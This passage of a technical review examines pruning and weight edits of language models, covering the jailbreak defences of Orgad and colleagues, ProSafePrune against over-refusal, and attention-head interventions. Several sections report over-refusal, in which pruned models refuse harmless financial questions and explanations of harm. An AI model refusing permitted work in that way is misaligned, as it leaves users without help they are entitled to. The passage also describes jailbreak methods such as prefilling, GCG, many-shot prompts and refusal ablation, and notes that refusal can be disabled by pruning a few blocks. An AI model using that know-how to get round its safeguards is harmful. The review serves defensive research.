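| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 | Rises by 0.10 | Less likely |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.03 | Rises by 0.03 | Less likely |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Falls by 0.10 | More likely |

A rise of 0.10 in the loss multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 0.9. If the scores were absolute values, the first and third weights would tie, although removing the first makes the model safer and removing the third makes it more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues prune only weights with strongly negative scores. When they pruned those with strongly positive scores instead, the models gave more harmful answers, so the sign does indicate whether removing weights makes a model safer or more dangerous.

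The estimate is exact only for very small changes to one weight at a time. It ignores how thousands of removals interact, so the pruned model still needs behavioural tests.

This score can also distinguish between a layer's query, key and value projections, which the method of Si and colleagues could not do because the three share their inputs. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ depends on both input $j$ and how output $i$ affects the rest of the computation, so a weight in $W_V$ and a weight in $W_K$ that multiply the same input will usually get different scores.

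### Setting aside weights that ordinary tasks need

To protect the model's ordinary abilities, Orgad and colleagues computed a second set of scores on 412 instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, after filtering out safety-related examples. For this set, they used absolute values to protect any weight that strongly influenced the answers in either direction.

If $S^s(q)$ is the share $q$ of weights that most support harmful answers, and $S^u(p)$ is the share $p$ that matter most for ordinary ones, the method prunes

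$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p),$$

the weights in the first set that are not in the second.

The published settings for Llama-3.1-8B, where $q$ was 0.004% of the weights and $p$ was 0.07%, suggest that the two sets overlap heavily. If the final set was about 0.0005% of the weights, the subtraction discarded roughly seven of every eight candidates. Two unrelated sets would have shared fewer than one candidate in a thousand. Most of the top-ranked weights for harmful answers therefore seem to matter for ordinary answers too, and the method removes only the rest.

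Orgad and colleagues took their harmful examples from AdvBench, using 412 requests for scoring and 100 to choose $p$ and $q$. To get harmful answers from models that normally refuse, they pruned the weights behind refusal, an attack they call refusal ablation, and collected what the models then wrote. They also left out the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Scoring worked much better without them, perhaps because the markers lead scoring to pick out weights that handle chat formatting.

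### The tests

Orgad and colleagues pruned three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They tested the models on 150 requests from HEx-PHI, a separate dataset, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. StrongREJECT, an automatic classifier, scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and relevant its information was. An answer that doesn't refuse but offers nothing usable gets a low score, which was not the case in the 2024 experiment by Hasan and colleagues.

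The eight jailbreaks were prefilling, refusal ablation, fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless ones, encoded requests, GCG, translated requests, and many-shot prompts, which show the model a long series of invented exchanges in which it complied. The utility tests covered factual recall, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following and open-ended helpfulness.

### Harmful answers after pruning

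After pruning, Llama's refusal rate on plain AdvBench requests rose from 85% to 99%, while Qwen2.5-14B refused all of them both before and after. Prefilling largely stopped working. Under that attack, Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 0.17 to zero. In a talk two months before the paper appeared, Orgad (2026) said that the pruned models usually returned to refusing after the supplied opening.

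The scores for five further attacks are below, with the intact model first:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 encoding | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| GCG | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with the AIM template | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
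| Many-shot, 256 examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

The near-total protection against AIM, a role-play template, held in all ten languages tested.

The GCG result is harder to interpret because Orgad and colleagues do not say outright whether they searched for a new suffix after pruning. They optimised a single suffix over 25 requests and tested it on the rest, and they describe running the attack against the pruned model, which suggests a new search. If they did search again, the attack failed even on the 25 requests used for optimisation, where the score was also 0.002. If they reused the old suffix, the result shows only that it does not transfer to the pruned model. They did not run GCG on the pruned Qwen models because on the intact ones it mostly produced compliant answers about unrelated subjects, such as fitness tips.

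Pruning did not reliably protect Llama against many-shot prompts. With four examples in the prompt, the pruned model scored 0.004 and the intact one 0.133. With 16 examples, the scores were 0.245 and 0.218, so pruning no longer helped. Some of the protection returned with longer prompts, mainly because the intact model's score kept rising. Both Qwen models stayed below 0.05 throughout.

The hardest test combined refusal ablation, which removes most of the model's ability to refuse, with prefilling, which starts the harmful answer for it. On HEx-PHI, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Elsewhere in the paper, Orgad and colleagues report larger reductions for this attack, of 82% to 95%, with a small loss of utility. Each of those figures is the best result among many settings, measured on the same 100 AdvBench requests they used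 to compare the settings. The HEx-PHI scores are a fairer guide to new requests, and by that measure about half of Llama's harmful capability survived.

The models' output under this attack also differs from an ordinary refusal. Llama often repeated warnings in a loop, while Qwen2.5-14B produced strings of a single letter. Orgad said that this happened only on harmful subjects. The coherence ratings are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-14B's rating fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on harmful requests, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 on trivia questions. A safety classifier that checks only for dangerous content would correctly pass such output, but a company is unlikely to want its product to answer that way.

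### Losses on ordinary tasks

The losses on general benchmarks were modest but real:

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| Mean of six reasoning tests | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| WikiText perplexity | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |

When Hasan and colleagues pruned 20% of LLaMA-2's attention weights, perplexity rose by 3%. Here it rose by 4% in Llama-3.1 and nearly 8% in Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but removing 40,000 well-chosen weights evidently disturbs a model at least as much as removing hundreds of millions of unimportant ones.

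Pruning did much more damage close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless questions about money, a field in which some requests, such as those about insider trading, are harmful. The pruned Llama refused 70.1% of them, up from 2.3% before pruning. The pruned Qwen models still answered, but the 14B model apologised first in 73.0% of cases and the 32B model in 45.9%. Neither had apologised before pruning.

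The pruned models also refused more often to discuss harm. When Orgad and colleagues asked why a request was harmful, pruning raised Llama's refusal rate from 50% to 100% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 1% to 99%. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B also refused 91% of yes-or-no questions about whether a request was harmful.

Orgad and colleagues argue that the pruned models can still recognise and explain harm despite these refusals. When they supplied the opening words of an answer to get past the refusals, the explanations were only somewhat worse, with scores falling from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen2.5-14B. Llama still labelled every harmful request as harmful, but it also mislabelled 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%. These results support the view that the pruned weights matter more for writing harmful text than for understanding it. Ordinary users, who don't write the start of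 the model's answers, would still encounter severe over-refusal.

### Random and next-ranked weights

Unlike Hasan et al. and Si et al., Orgad et al. ran a random control. From every query, key, value, output and MLP matrix in every layer, they removed as many random weights as the method had removed, with nearly the same distribution of absolute values. Removing these random weights had almost no effect on harmful answers or on utility.

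The random control rules out the number and size of the removed weights as an explanation. General damage could still be the explanation, because targeted pruning damaged the models while random pruning did not. A control that lowered utility as much as targeted pruning did would be more informative, and two other experiments come close to that.

In the first, Orgad and colleagues kept the selected weights and pruned the next-ranked set of about the same size. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less, especially under refusal ablation with prefilling and in the Qwen models. In Llama, it harmed instruction following more than pruning the original set did. If general damage alone explained the drop in harmful answers, the more damaging set should have reduced them more. But the next-ranked weights did have some effect, so the weights behind harmful answers have no sharp boundary, and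 0.0005% is just a convenient cutoff.

The other experiment applied the method to factual knowledge, using the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions instead of harmful answers. Factual accuracy and harmful capability declined together, roughly linearly. So the method does not find a cleanly removable set of weights for every ability it targets.

### Transfer between kinds of harm

A defence needs to work on kinds of harm that weren't in its calibration data, so Orgad and colleagues scored weights on one kind of harm and tested the pruned model on another. They excluded by hand any requests that fit both kinds, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, which is also a privacy harm. Pruning with malware examples alone also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and results for the other pairs were similar. The sets of weights chosen for different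 harms overlapped much more with each other than with the set for trivia questions.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that different harmful answers share one mechanism. The shared weights may instead help the model keep complying with a request it has learned to refuse, whatever the subject. The refusals of harmless financial questions fit this explanation well, since insider trading has little in common with malware except that models refuse to help with both.

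The results also only partly support the word "unified" in the paper's title. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as harmful medical tips, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated harmless questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Pruning the weights identified using harmful requests reduced this effect only occasionally. Orgad and colleagues had to score the weights again, using the bad advice itself, to reduce it consistently.

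### Aligned and pretrained models

The earlier evidence that pruning mainly helps models with substantial safety training came from very few models. Orgad and colleagues compared fourteen. For each, they tried many values of $p$ and $q$ and chose the pair that reduced harmfulness most while lowering TriviaQA accuracy by at most 0.05. They tested only the chat models with refusal ablation added.

| Model | Prefilling | Refusal ablation and prefilling |
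|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 47.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 93.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained | 93.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, pretrained | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained | 37.1% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, mid-training | 46.4% | – |
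| OLMo-3-7B, long context | 70.4% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

In every model family, harmful answers were easier to remove from the chat model than from the pretrained one. The gap was tiny for Qwen, whose pretrained models already refused or added warnings in 40% to 48% of cases. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of safe behaviour.

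Pruning mostly strengthened refusal in Mistral-7B-Instruct and left its ability to write harmful answers in place. Under prefilling, pruning reduced harmfulness by 65.5%, or by 90.4% when twice the accuracy loss was allowed. But refusals and warnings had risen from 40% to over 80%. Once refusal ablation removed them, the reductions were 12.2% and 39.7%.

The same may be true of the previous version of this model after Si and colleagues pruned it, since its refusals also rose sharply. But their method removed different weights, so only a test with refusal ablated could show whether it is.

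OLMo-3 gives the closest view of how training changes the effect of pruning, because its developers published checkpoints from every stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, pruning worked well only while refusal was intact. After DPO, which trains a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, pruning worked even when refusal was ablated. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first teaches refusal and later concentrates support for harmful answers in a small set of weights that pruning can remove.

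The increase from 38.5% to 83.1% is large, but it occurs in one family of models, and the DPO checkpoint had also trained for longer. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether DPO or something else caused the increase. Model size also seems to matter. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models under prefilling, pruning could not separate harmful from ordinary abilities at 1.5B, did so with significant losses at 7B, and worked best at 14B and 32B. Results from the 7B chat models used in most pruning experiments may therefore understate how well the method works in larger models.

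### Which matrices and layers lose weights

Orgad and colleagues do not report how many of the removed weights were in query, key, value, output or MLP matrices, though they must have had these counts to build the random control. In her talk, Orgad said the method prunes every matrix, including all four attention projections, and usually removes 100 weights or fewer from each.

This is consistent with the removed weights being spread evenly across the weight matrices. If 0.0005% of each matrix were removed, a 4096 by 4096 query or output projection in Llama would lose about 84 weights, and each smaller key or value projection about 21. The attention layers would lose roughly 6,700 weights in all, a sixth of the total, and the MLP layers would lose most of the rest. These are estimates, and even exact counts would not show which weights produced the benefit.

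The paper therefore supports pruning attention projections only indirectly. It shows that removing individual weights from attention and MLP layers together can reduce jailbreaks, and that the choice of weights matters, but it gives no reason to prefer attention. Orgad and colleagues tested pruning the selected weights in only some layers, but they never tested pruning only the selected attention weights.

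In that test, they used the same selection of weights but pruned only those within a continuous range of blocks, then measured harmfulness under refusal ablation with prefilling. In Llama, pruning the first 16 of 32 blocks gave a score of 0.41, while pruning the last 16 gave 0.67, the same as the intact model. The best range of 16 began at the third block and gave 0.32, about as low as pruning the whole model. No range of eight blocks that they tried scored below 0.61. In the Qwen models, pruning the best range of half the blocks was much less effective than pruning the whole model, with scores of 0.36 against 0.13 for the 14B model and 0.62 against 0.46 for the 32B model.

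Refusal was far more concentrated than harmful answering. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive blocks removed refusal as thoroughly as pruning them everywhere. These blocks lay between the middle and upper part of each Qwen model and somewhat earlier in Llama. An attacker can therefore disable refusal by pruning a few blocks, while a defender has to prune across at least half the model to remove harmful answers. If these three models are typical, a defence that pruned only a few attention layers would have to work by strengthening refusal.

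### Fine-tuning the pruned models

Later training can change the pruned weights again. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, weakened the protection more in some models than in others. The pruned Llama remained 88% less harmful than the intact Llama given the same training, but the pruned Qwen2.5-32B was only 32% less harmful than its intact version.

Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, choosing the learning rate that did the most damage. This restored much of the lost ability. Orgad said the ability came back almost entirely when the attacker added prefilling, and that a larger or better training run might restore more. She did not present the pruning method as a defence against jailbreaks, but said it could be the beginning of one.

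The recovered answers were often less useful than their scores suggested. When asked to develop a tool for writing fake business reviews, the intact model listed the tool's features in detail, while the pruned model only named the tool and described it in one sentence. The answers scored 0.95 and 0.81 respectively on StrongREJECT. Orgad and colleagues therefore had another language model rate how much each answer would help a malicious user, on a scale from 1 to 10. The intact models had a median rating of 9, and the pruned models received more ratings between 1 and 4. This small amount of training did not fully restore the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, but many of their answers were still useful to an attacker.

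Anyone who can download a pruned model can run such training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could hold the pruned weights at zero throughout training. Orgad had not tried this and doubted that it would help. In earlier work with a different method, resetting the weights to zero after fine-tuning had not removed the restored behaviour, because the model had learned another way to produce it.

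## Pruning to reduce over-refusal

Some chat models refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room because the question contains the word "kill". Pruning against jailbreaks can make this worse. The method of Si and colleagues doubled over-refusal in Mistral-7B. In *ProSafePrune*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead edited weights to make models answer more requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, which they call pseudo-harmful, while still refusing harmful ones. Their edit covers all four attention projections and the MLP layers. They also edited each projection by itself, which none of the jailbreak experiments described so far did.

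### A harm signal in harmless requests

To look for the cause of over-refusal, Chen and colleagues trained a probe for every weight matrix in every layer. Each probe is a logistic regression that classifies an instruction as harmful or safe from the matrix's output, averaged over the instruction's tokens. They then applied the probes to pseudo-harmful instructions.

The probes rated these instructions as harmful in the early layers of LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the words the instructions share with harmful ones. The ratings fell in the middle layers, then rose again in the deeper layers of LLaMA-2 but stayed low in those of LLaMA-3. LLaMA-2 also refused 38.5% of the harmless requests in PHTest, a set of pseudo-harmful prompts, while LLaMA-3 refused 10.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that heavy safety training distorts how the model represents such requests,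 so its later layers carry too strong a signal of harm.

Two models are too few to establish that link. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, saw a similar pattern in LLaMA-2 7B, where harmful and over-refused requests were separate at layer 13 and overlapped more in deeper layers. But they judged this by eye from plots, and the two papers share an author, so this result supports the link only modestly.

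### Projecting directions out of the weights

The method starts by running 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 200 pseudo-harmful instructions through the model. The pseudo-harmful ones come from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. GPT-4o scored their harmfulness, and Chen and colleagues kept those with mid-range scores.

For a weight matrix $W$, each instruction yields one output vector, averaged over its tokens. The vectors for safe, unsafe and pseudo-harmful instructions form three matrices $A^{(s)}$, $A^{(u)}$ and $A^{(p)}$. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the vectors in each matrix are largest overall. Chen and colleagues keep the top 16 as the columns of $U^{(t)}$ and compute

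$$\Pi^{(t)} = U^{(t)}U^{(t)\top}, \qquad t \in \{s,u,p\}.$$

Multiplying a vector by $\Pi^{(t)}$ keeps the part that lies along those 16 directions and discards the rest. The three projections combine into one operator:

$$\Omega = (I-\Pi^{(s)})\,\Pi^{(u)}\,\Pi^{(p)}.$$

Reading from the right, $\Omega$ takes the pseudo-harmful part of an output, keeps what also lies along harmful directions, and drops whatever lies along safe ones. The edit subtracts the result from the weights:

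$$W' = (I-\lambda\Omega)W,$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.

Suppose that outputs had only two coordinates, with the first signalling harm and the second ordinary content. Let the harmful direction be the first axis, the safe direction the second, and the pseudo-harmful direction the diagonal between them. With $\lambda = 1$, the edit has these effects:

| Instruction | Output before | Output after |
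|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmful | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harmful | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Safe | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |

The harm signal disappears from the pseudo-harmful instruction, but the harmful instruction also loses half of its signal, because the same weights process every input. Chen and colleagues measured this side effect in LLaMA-2 7B as the share of the harmful subspace, in squared norm, that $\Omega$ captures. It stayed below 11.5% in every layer. (The same measure gives 25% in the toy example.)

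The method removes a low-rank component from the matrix, which slightly changes nearly every weight. This is not pruning in the strict sense, which sets chosen weights to zero. Like ordinary pruning, the edit is permanent and adds no work at run time. Answering 200 OR-Bench prompts took 16 minutes, compared with 20 to 43 minutes for three methods that intervene while the model runs.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the edit removes only a small share of a matrix's squared weights, at most

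$$\frac{\lVert \Omega W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2} \le \frac{r}{\mathrm{sr}(W)}, \qquad \mathrm{sr}(W) = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_2^2},$$

where $r$ is 16 and the stable rank $\mathrm{sr}(W)$ measures how evenly the matrix spreads its weight over different directions. The bound is between 5.3% and 7.6% in the five models they checked. They infer that the edit can hardly affect general ability, but this doesn't follow. The method picks directions in which real outputs are large, so a small share of the weights could account for a much larger share of what the matrix passes on. Benchmark scores are better evidence.

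### Choosing the layers

The edit covers only a few layers, chosen by how well they separate the three kinds of instruction. For each output vector, the silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is its mean distance to vectors of its own kind and $b$ its distance to the nearest other kind. A score near 1 means clear separation and a score near 0 means overlap. The middle layers of LLaMA-2 7B scored highest, but only about 0.06, so the groups overlapped heavily even there.

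Chen and colleagues then used 50 pseudo-harmful and harmful instructions to search the five to ten layers around the peak for the best balance between answering pseudo-harmful instructions and refusing harmful ones. They chose layers 13 to 16 of the 32 in LLaMA-2 7B and one layer in each Qwen2.5 model. In LLaMA-2, editing the middle four layers raised the share of OR-Bench requests that the model answered from 11% to 73%, while editing the first four raised it to only 14% and the last four to only 13%.

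### The value projection

Chen and colleagues edited one type of matrix at a time in LLaMA-2 7B and counted how many of 200 OR-Bench requests the model answered:

| Matrices edited | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| Query | 10.5% |
| Key | 11.5% |
| Value | 30.5% |
| Output | 16.0% |
| MLP | 19.0% |
| All | 73.0% |

Pruning the value projection had by far the largest effect. The model answered 39 more requests, compared with 16 more after pruning the MLP layers, which have about eight times as many weights. Pruning the query and key projections had no effect, and the gain of ten requests from pruning the output projection could be chance. Over-refusal in these layers seems to depend more on what information the attention heads copy than on which tokens they attend to.

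The gains from the single-matrix edits add up to 32.5 points, but editing everything together gained 62, so about half of the gain depends on changing several matrices at once. Chen and colleagues did not edit the four attention projections together without the MLP layers, so attention's share of the gain is unknown. They also report no harmful-request scores for the single-matrix edits, so it is unclear whether editing only $W_V$ would offer a better or worse balance than the full edit.

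### Results against other methods

The tests used four sets of harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench-Hard, PHTest, XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful ones (AdvBench and JailbreakBench). The WildGuard classifier labeled which answers were refusals. Although the tests included JailbreakBench, the paper describes no jailbreak attack, so its safety scores measure how often the model still refuses harmful requests, not how often jailbreaks succeed.

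All three rival methods work at run time. Self-CD compares the model's predictions with and without a safety prompt and suppresses refusal words accordingly. SCANS shifts internal vectors along a refusal direction, and Surgical removes a direction associated with false refusals. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B:

| Method | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | XSTest answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench refused | JailbreakBench refused |
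|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.0% | 61.5% | 66.0% | 58.3% | 100% | 96% |
| Self-CD | 43.5% | 81.5% | 86.0% | 78.7% | 96.5% | 89% |
| SCANS | 27.0% | 85.0% | 88.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 94% |
| Surgical | 57.5% | 88.5% | 81.2% | 72.7% | 99.5% | 95% |
| ProSafePrune | 73.0% | 94.5% | 88.8% | 81.7% | 98.5% | 94% |

After pruning, the model designed a chatbot for moderating harmful content, a request it had previously refused. Over-refusal fell most on OR-Bench, which supplied the calibration examples, but it also fell on PHTest, XSTest and OKTest.

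Absolute rates depend on the judge and the setup. When Chen, Hao and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 7B on OR-Bench-Hard with GPT-5.1 as judge, the intact model answered 26.5% of the requests, compared with 11.0% in the ProSafePrune paper. SCANS and Surgical also scored more than ten points higher than in that paper, though in the same order.

Across all seven models, the benefit was large where over-refusal had been severe and small elsewhere. The second column averages the four pseudo-harmful sets:

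| Model | Pseudo-harmful answered | AdvBench refused | JailbreakBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 49.2% → 84.5% | 100% → 98.5% | 96% → 94% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 49.4% → 74.9% | 100% → 99.5% | 97% → 96% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 52.6% → 78.3% | 100% → 98.5% | 90% → 86% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 73.3% → 86.8% | 99% → 96.5% | 95% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.0% → 92.2% | 99.5% → 98.5% | 92% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.7% → 92.2% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 92% → 88% |
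| Qwen3 32B | 89.6% → 91.1% | 99.5% → 99.5% | 93% → 94% |

General accuracy changed little after pruning, which rules out serious damage but does not show an improvement. In LLaMA-2 7B, MMLU rose from 37.1% to 39.6%, CommonsenseQA from 49.0% to 53.0% and GSM8K from 23.0% to 25.5%. Chen and colleagues interpret these gains as relief from an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by safety training. But each test had only 200 to 280 questions, so the gains amount to five to eight questions each. Across 15 comparisons in five models, only one score changed by more than ten questions, a gain of 15 on CommonsenseQA in LLaMA-2 13B. Qwen2.5 7B lost about five questions on MMLU and four on GSM8K.

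### The exchange with safety

Pruning probably caused a small loss of safety, which Chen and colleagues describe as negligible. No change in the table is larger than five prompts, and each could be due to chance, but refusals of harmful requests fell in 11 of the 14 comparisons and rose in only one. Across all seven models, the number of harmful requests that were not refused rose from 50 to 80 out of 2,100. This is weaker evidence than 2,100 different prompts would give, because every model was tested on the same 300.

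ProSafePrune raised LLaMA-2 7B's compliance with harmless requests by 35 points and lowered its refusal of harmful ones by about two. In the Qwen2.5 models, the gain in compliance was close to the loss in refusal. This trade-off is hard to see in the paper's summary score, which averages six benchmarks, four of them measuring compliance. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 91.2 to 92.6 on that score. The gain shrinks to about 0.4 points if compliance and safety get equal weight, as they do in the paper's definition. SCANS does better than ProSafePrune on this model under either weighting.

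The tradeoff between reducing over-refusal and refusing harmful prompts is clearest when the edit is strengthened. As $\lambda$ went from 0 to 1 in Qwen2.5 14B, compliance on OR-Bench rose from 86% to 95.5% and refusals on JailbreakBench fell from 92% to 85%. Editing more layers of the Qwen models also increased compliance with both harmless and harmful prompts. In LLaMA-2 7B, removing $\Pi^{(p)}$ from the formula, so that the edit targeted harmful directions in general, raised OR-Bench compliance to 90.5% but cut refusals to 79.5% on AdvBench and 71% on JailbreakBench. The pseudo-harmful projection therefore appears to make the edit more selective, but the edit still reduces refusals of harmful prompts.

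Work on steering suggests why refusals of harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, added eleven refusal directions to the internal vectors of chat models. The directions differed substantially, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but strengthening any of them raised both kinds of refusal in parallel. Removing the safety direction suppressed both. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, likewise argue that removing one global refusal direction corrects over-refusal only incidentally and disrupts refusal more broadly.

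Joad and colleagues found that distinct refusal directions can have the same effect on behaviour, which weakens one of Chen and colleagues' arguments. Chen and colleagues concluded that over-refusal needs a multi-dimensional edit because the refusal directions for categories such as privacy and violence differ from the average direction. Their comparison with Surgical on LLaMA-2 7B supports a multi-dimensional edit better, since ProSafePrune gained nearly ten more points of compliance with one point less refusal. The choice of direction can also matter within single-direction methods. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that optimised directions in Gemma 2 2B gave an equal or better balance than the usual difference of averages.

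Removing whole layers, a cruder form of pruning, led to a much worse trade-off. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) covers small models pruned this way and then retrained. Before pruning, a Qwen model refused 51% of harmless prompts and 97% of unsafe ones. After pruning and one round of retraining that used no safety data, it refused 6% of the harmless prompts and 50% of the unsafe ones.

Fine-tuning can sometimes avoid the trade-off between jailbreak resistance and over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues trained models on harmful, ordinary and over-refused requests while keeping updates for the over-refused ones out of the main refusal directions. Gemma 7B then answered 92% of XSTest instead of 70%, and its safety score on JailbreakBench rose from 90% to 97%. *TERM* (2026) tests a defence that acts while the model runs, and reports stronger jailbreak defence and fewer needless refusals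 than seven other run-time methods on three models. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, but no weight-removal method has yet convincingly avoided it.

None of this shows how ProSafePrune affects ASR. LLaMA-2 refuses AdvBench requests in almost any template, so the edited model could score 98.5% on the bare requests even if the edit had substantially damaged its safety. If the edit has weakened the model's internal signal of harm, jailbreaks that disguise a harmful request may succeed more often. Running the 2,250 prompts from 2024 on the edited LLaMA-2 would be an easy first test, followed by new GCG searches against the edited weights.

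### Combining the two kinds of pruning

Nobody appears to have published work that combines ProSafePrune with pruning aimed at jailbreaks. The Mistral-7B model that Si and colleagues pruned is the obvious model to test this on, because its over-refusal rate is high.

The two edits are at least arithmetically compatible. The method of Si and colleagues mostly disconnects whole inputs. If each row of $W$ is one output, this sets entire columns to zero. Multiplying by $(I-\lambda\Omega)$ from the left keeps those columns at zero, so ProSafePrune could not reconnect the inputs. It would partly refill the isolated zeros left by Wanda or by the method of Orgad and colleagues, because it mixes each weight with others in the same column. For those methods, it would be safer to apply ProSafePrune before computing the pruning scores.

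ProSafePrune could undo the benefits of pruning against jailbreaks, because that pruning seems to work partly by making refusal more likely, while ProSafePrune works by making it less likely. A useful experiment would apply both, adjust $\lambda$ until over-refusal returned to the intact model's level, and then run fresh attacks on the resulting model. If ASR stayed well below that of the intact model, the jailbreak pruning would have done more than make the model refuse more often.

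## Scaling attention heads or skipping layers while the model runs

Pruning removes weights for every prompt, harmful or harmless. Researchers can instead keep the weights and change how much some heads or layers contribute while the model runs, which lets them treat prompts differently. Several of these experiments change only attention, so they avoid the main problem with the pruning studies, most of which also removed MLP weights.

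### Overwriting a few heads

In *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* (2025), Arai, Shibahara and colleagues looked for the heads that lead LLaMA-2 7B Chat to comply with a jailbreak. The details and most of the figures below come from their earlier version in Japanese, *LLMのアテンションヘッドに着目したジェイルブレイク攻撃の分析と防御手法の提案* (2025).

They took 20 AdvBench requests that the model refused, each with a GCG version that it answered. While the model processed the GCG version, they replaced one head's output with the output of the same head on the plain request. They then measured how much less likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure":

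$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = P(\text{Sure}\mid p^{s}) - P(\text{Sure}\mid p^{s},\; a_h := a_h(p)).$$

Here $p$ is the refused request, $p^{s}$ is its GCG version, and $a_h$ is the output of head $h$. Averaging over the 20 pairs gave a score for each of the model's 1,024 heads.

Without any replacement, the probability of "Sure" averaged 0.768. For about 93% of the heads, replacement changed it by less than 0.05, but replacing one head in layer 4 lowered it by 0.695, and replacing one in layer 8 lowered it by 0.663. The two drops add up to far more than 0.768, so the heads can't be acting independently, and the attack seems to need both.

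The defence mixes the output of the top-scoring heads with their average output on 20 refused requests, $\bar a_h$:

$$a_h' = (1-\lambda)\,a_h + \lambda\,\bar a_h.$$

It does this only while the model produces the first token of its answer. Arai and colleagues tested it on 160 GCG prompts, 130 AutoDAN prompts and the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval:

| Heads changed | $\lambda$ | GCG success | AutoDAN success | Harmless requests newly refused |
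|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.0% | 30.8% | – |
| Layer 4, head 1 | 1 | 13.8% | 30.8% | 0% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 1 | 15.6% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| Top three | 0.75 | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Top four | 0.5 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Top four | 1 | 2.5% | 0% | 28.3% |
| Top five | 0.75 | 0.6% | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Accuracy on four standard tests fell by at most two points in the three settings they favoured. The English version reports that average attack success on this model fell from 39.3% to 1.1%.

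The head in layer 4 matters for GCG but not for AutoDAN. The head in layer 10 matters for both, but changing it, unlike changing the heads in layers 4 and 8, also made the model refuse some harmless requests. With $\lambda = 1$, adding the head in layer 14 to the top three heads raised the share of harmless requests newly refused from 10.4% to 28.3%. Arai and colleagues ranked the heads using only GCG prompts, so other attacks may depend on heads that their ranking missed.

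They tested every setting on the same fixed prompts, so the results do not show how well the defence would work against a new GCG search. The scoring is also generous, because it counts an attack as failed if any phrase from a list of refusals appears in the first 32 tokens, and the list includes "Hello!". A model that apologised and then complied would count as safe, which is especially concerning because the defence acts only on the first token.

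With $\lambda = 1$, a head's output no longer depends on the prompt. A permanent edit could have the same effect at every position by zeroing the head's block of $W_O$ and adding the constant vector $\bar a_h W_{O,h}$ to the layer's output. Zeroing the block is pruning, but the constant comes from refused requests and may itself push the model towards refusing. Arai and colleagues did not report a test with zeros in place of the average, so the benefit of removing these heads is unknown.

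### How AttentionSwitch chooses and scales heads

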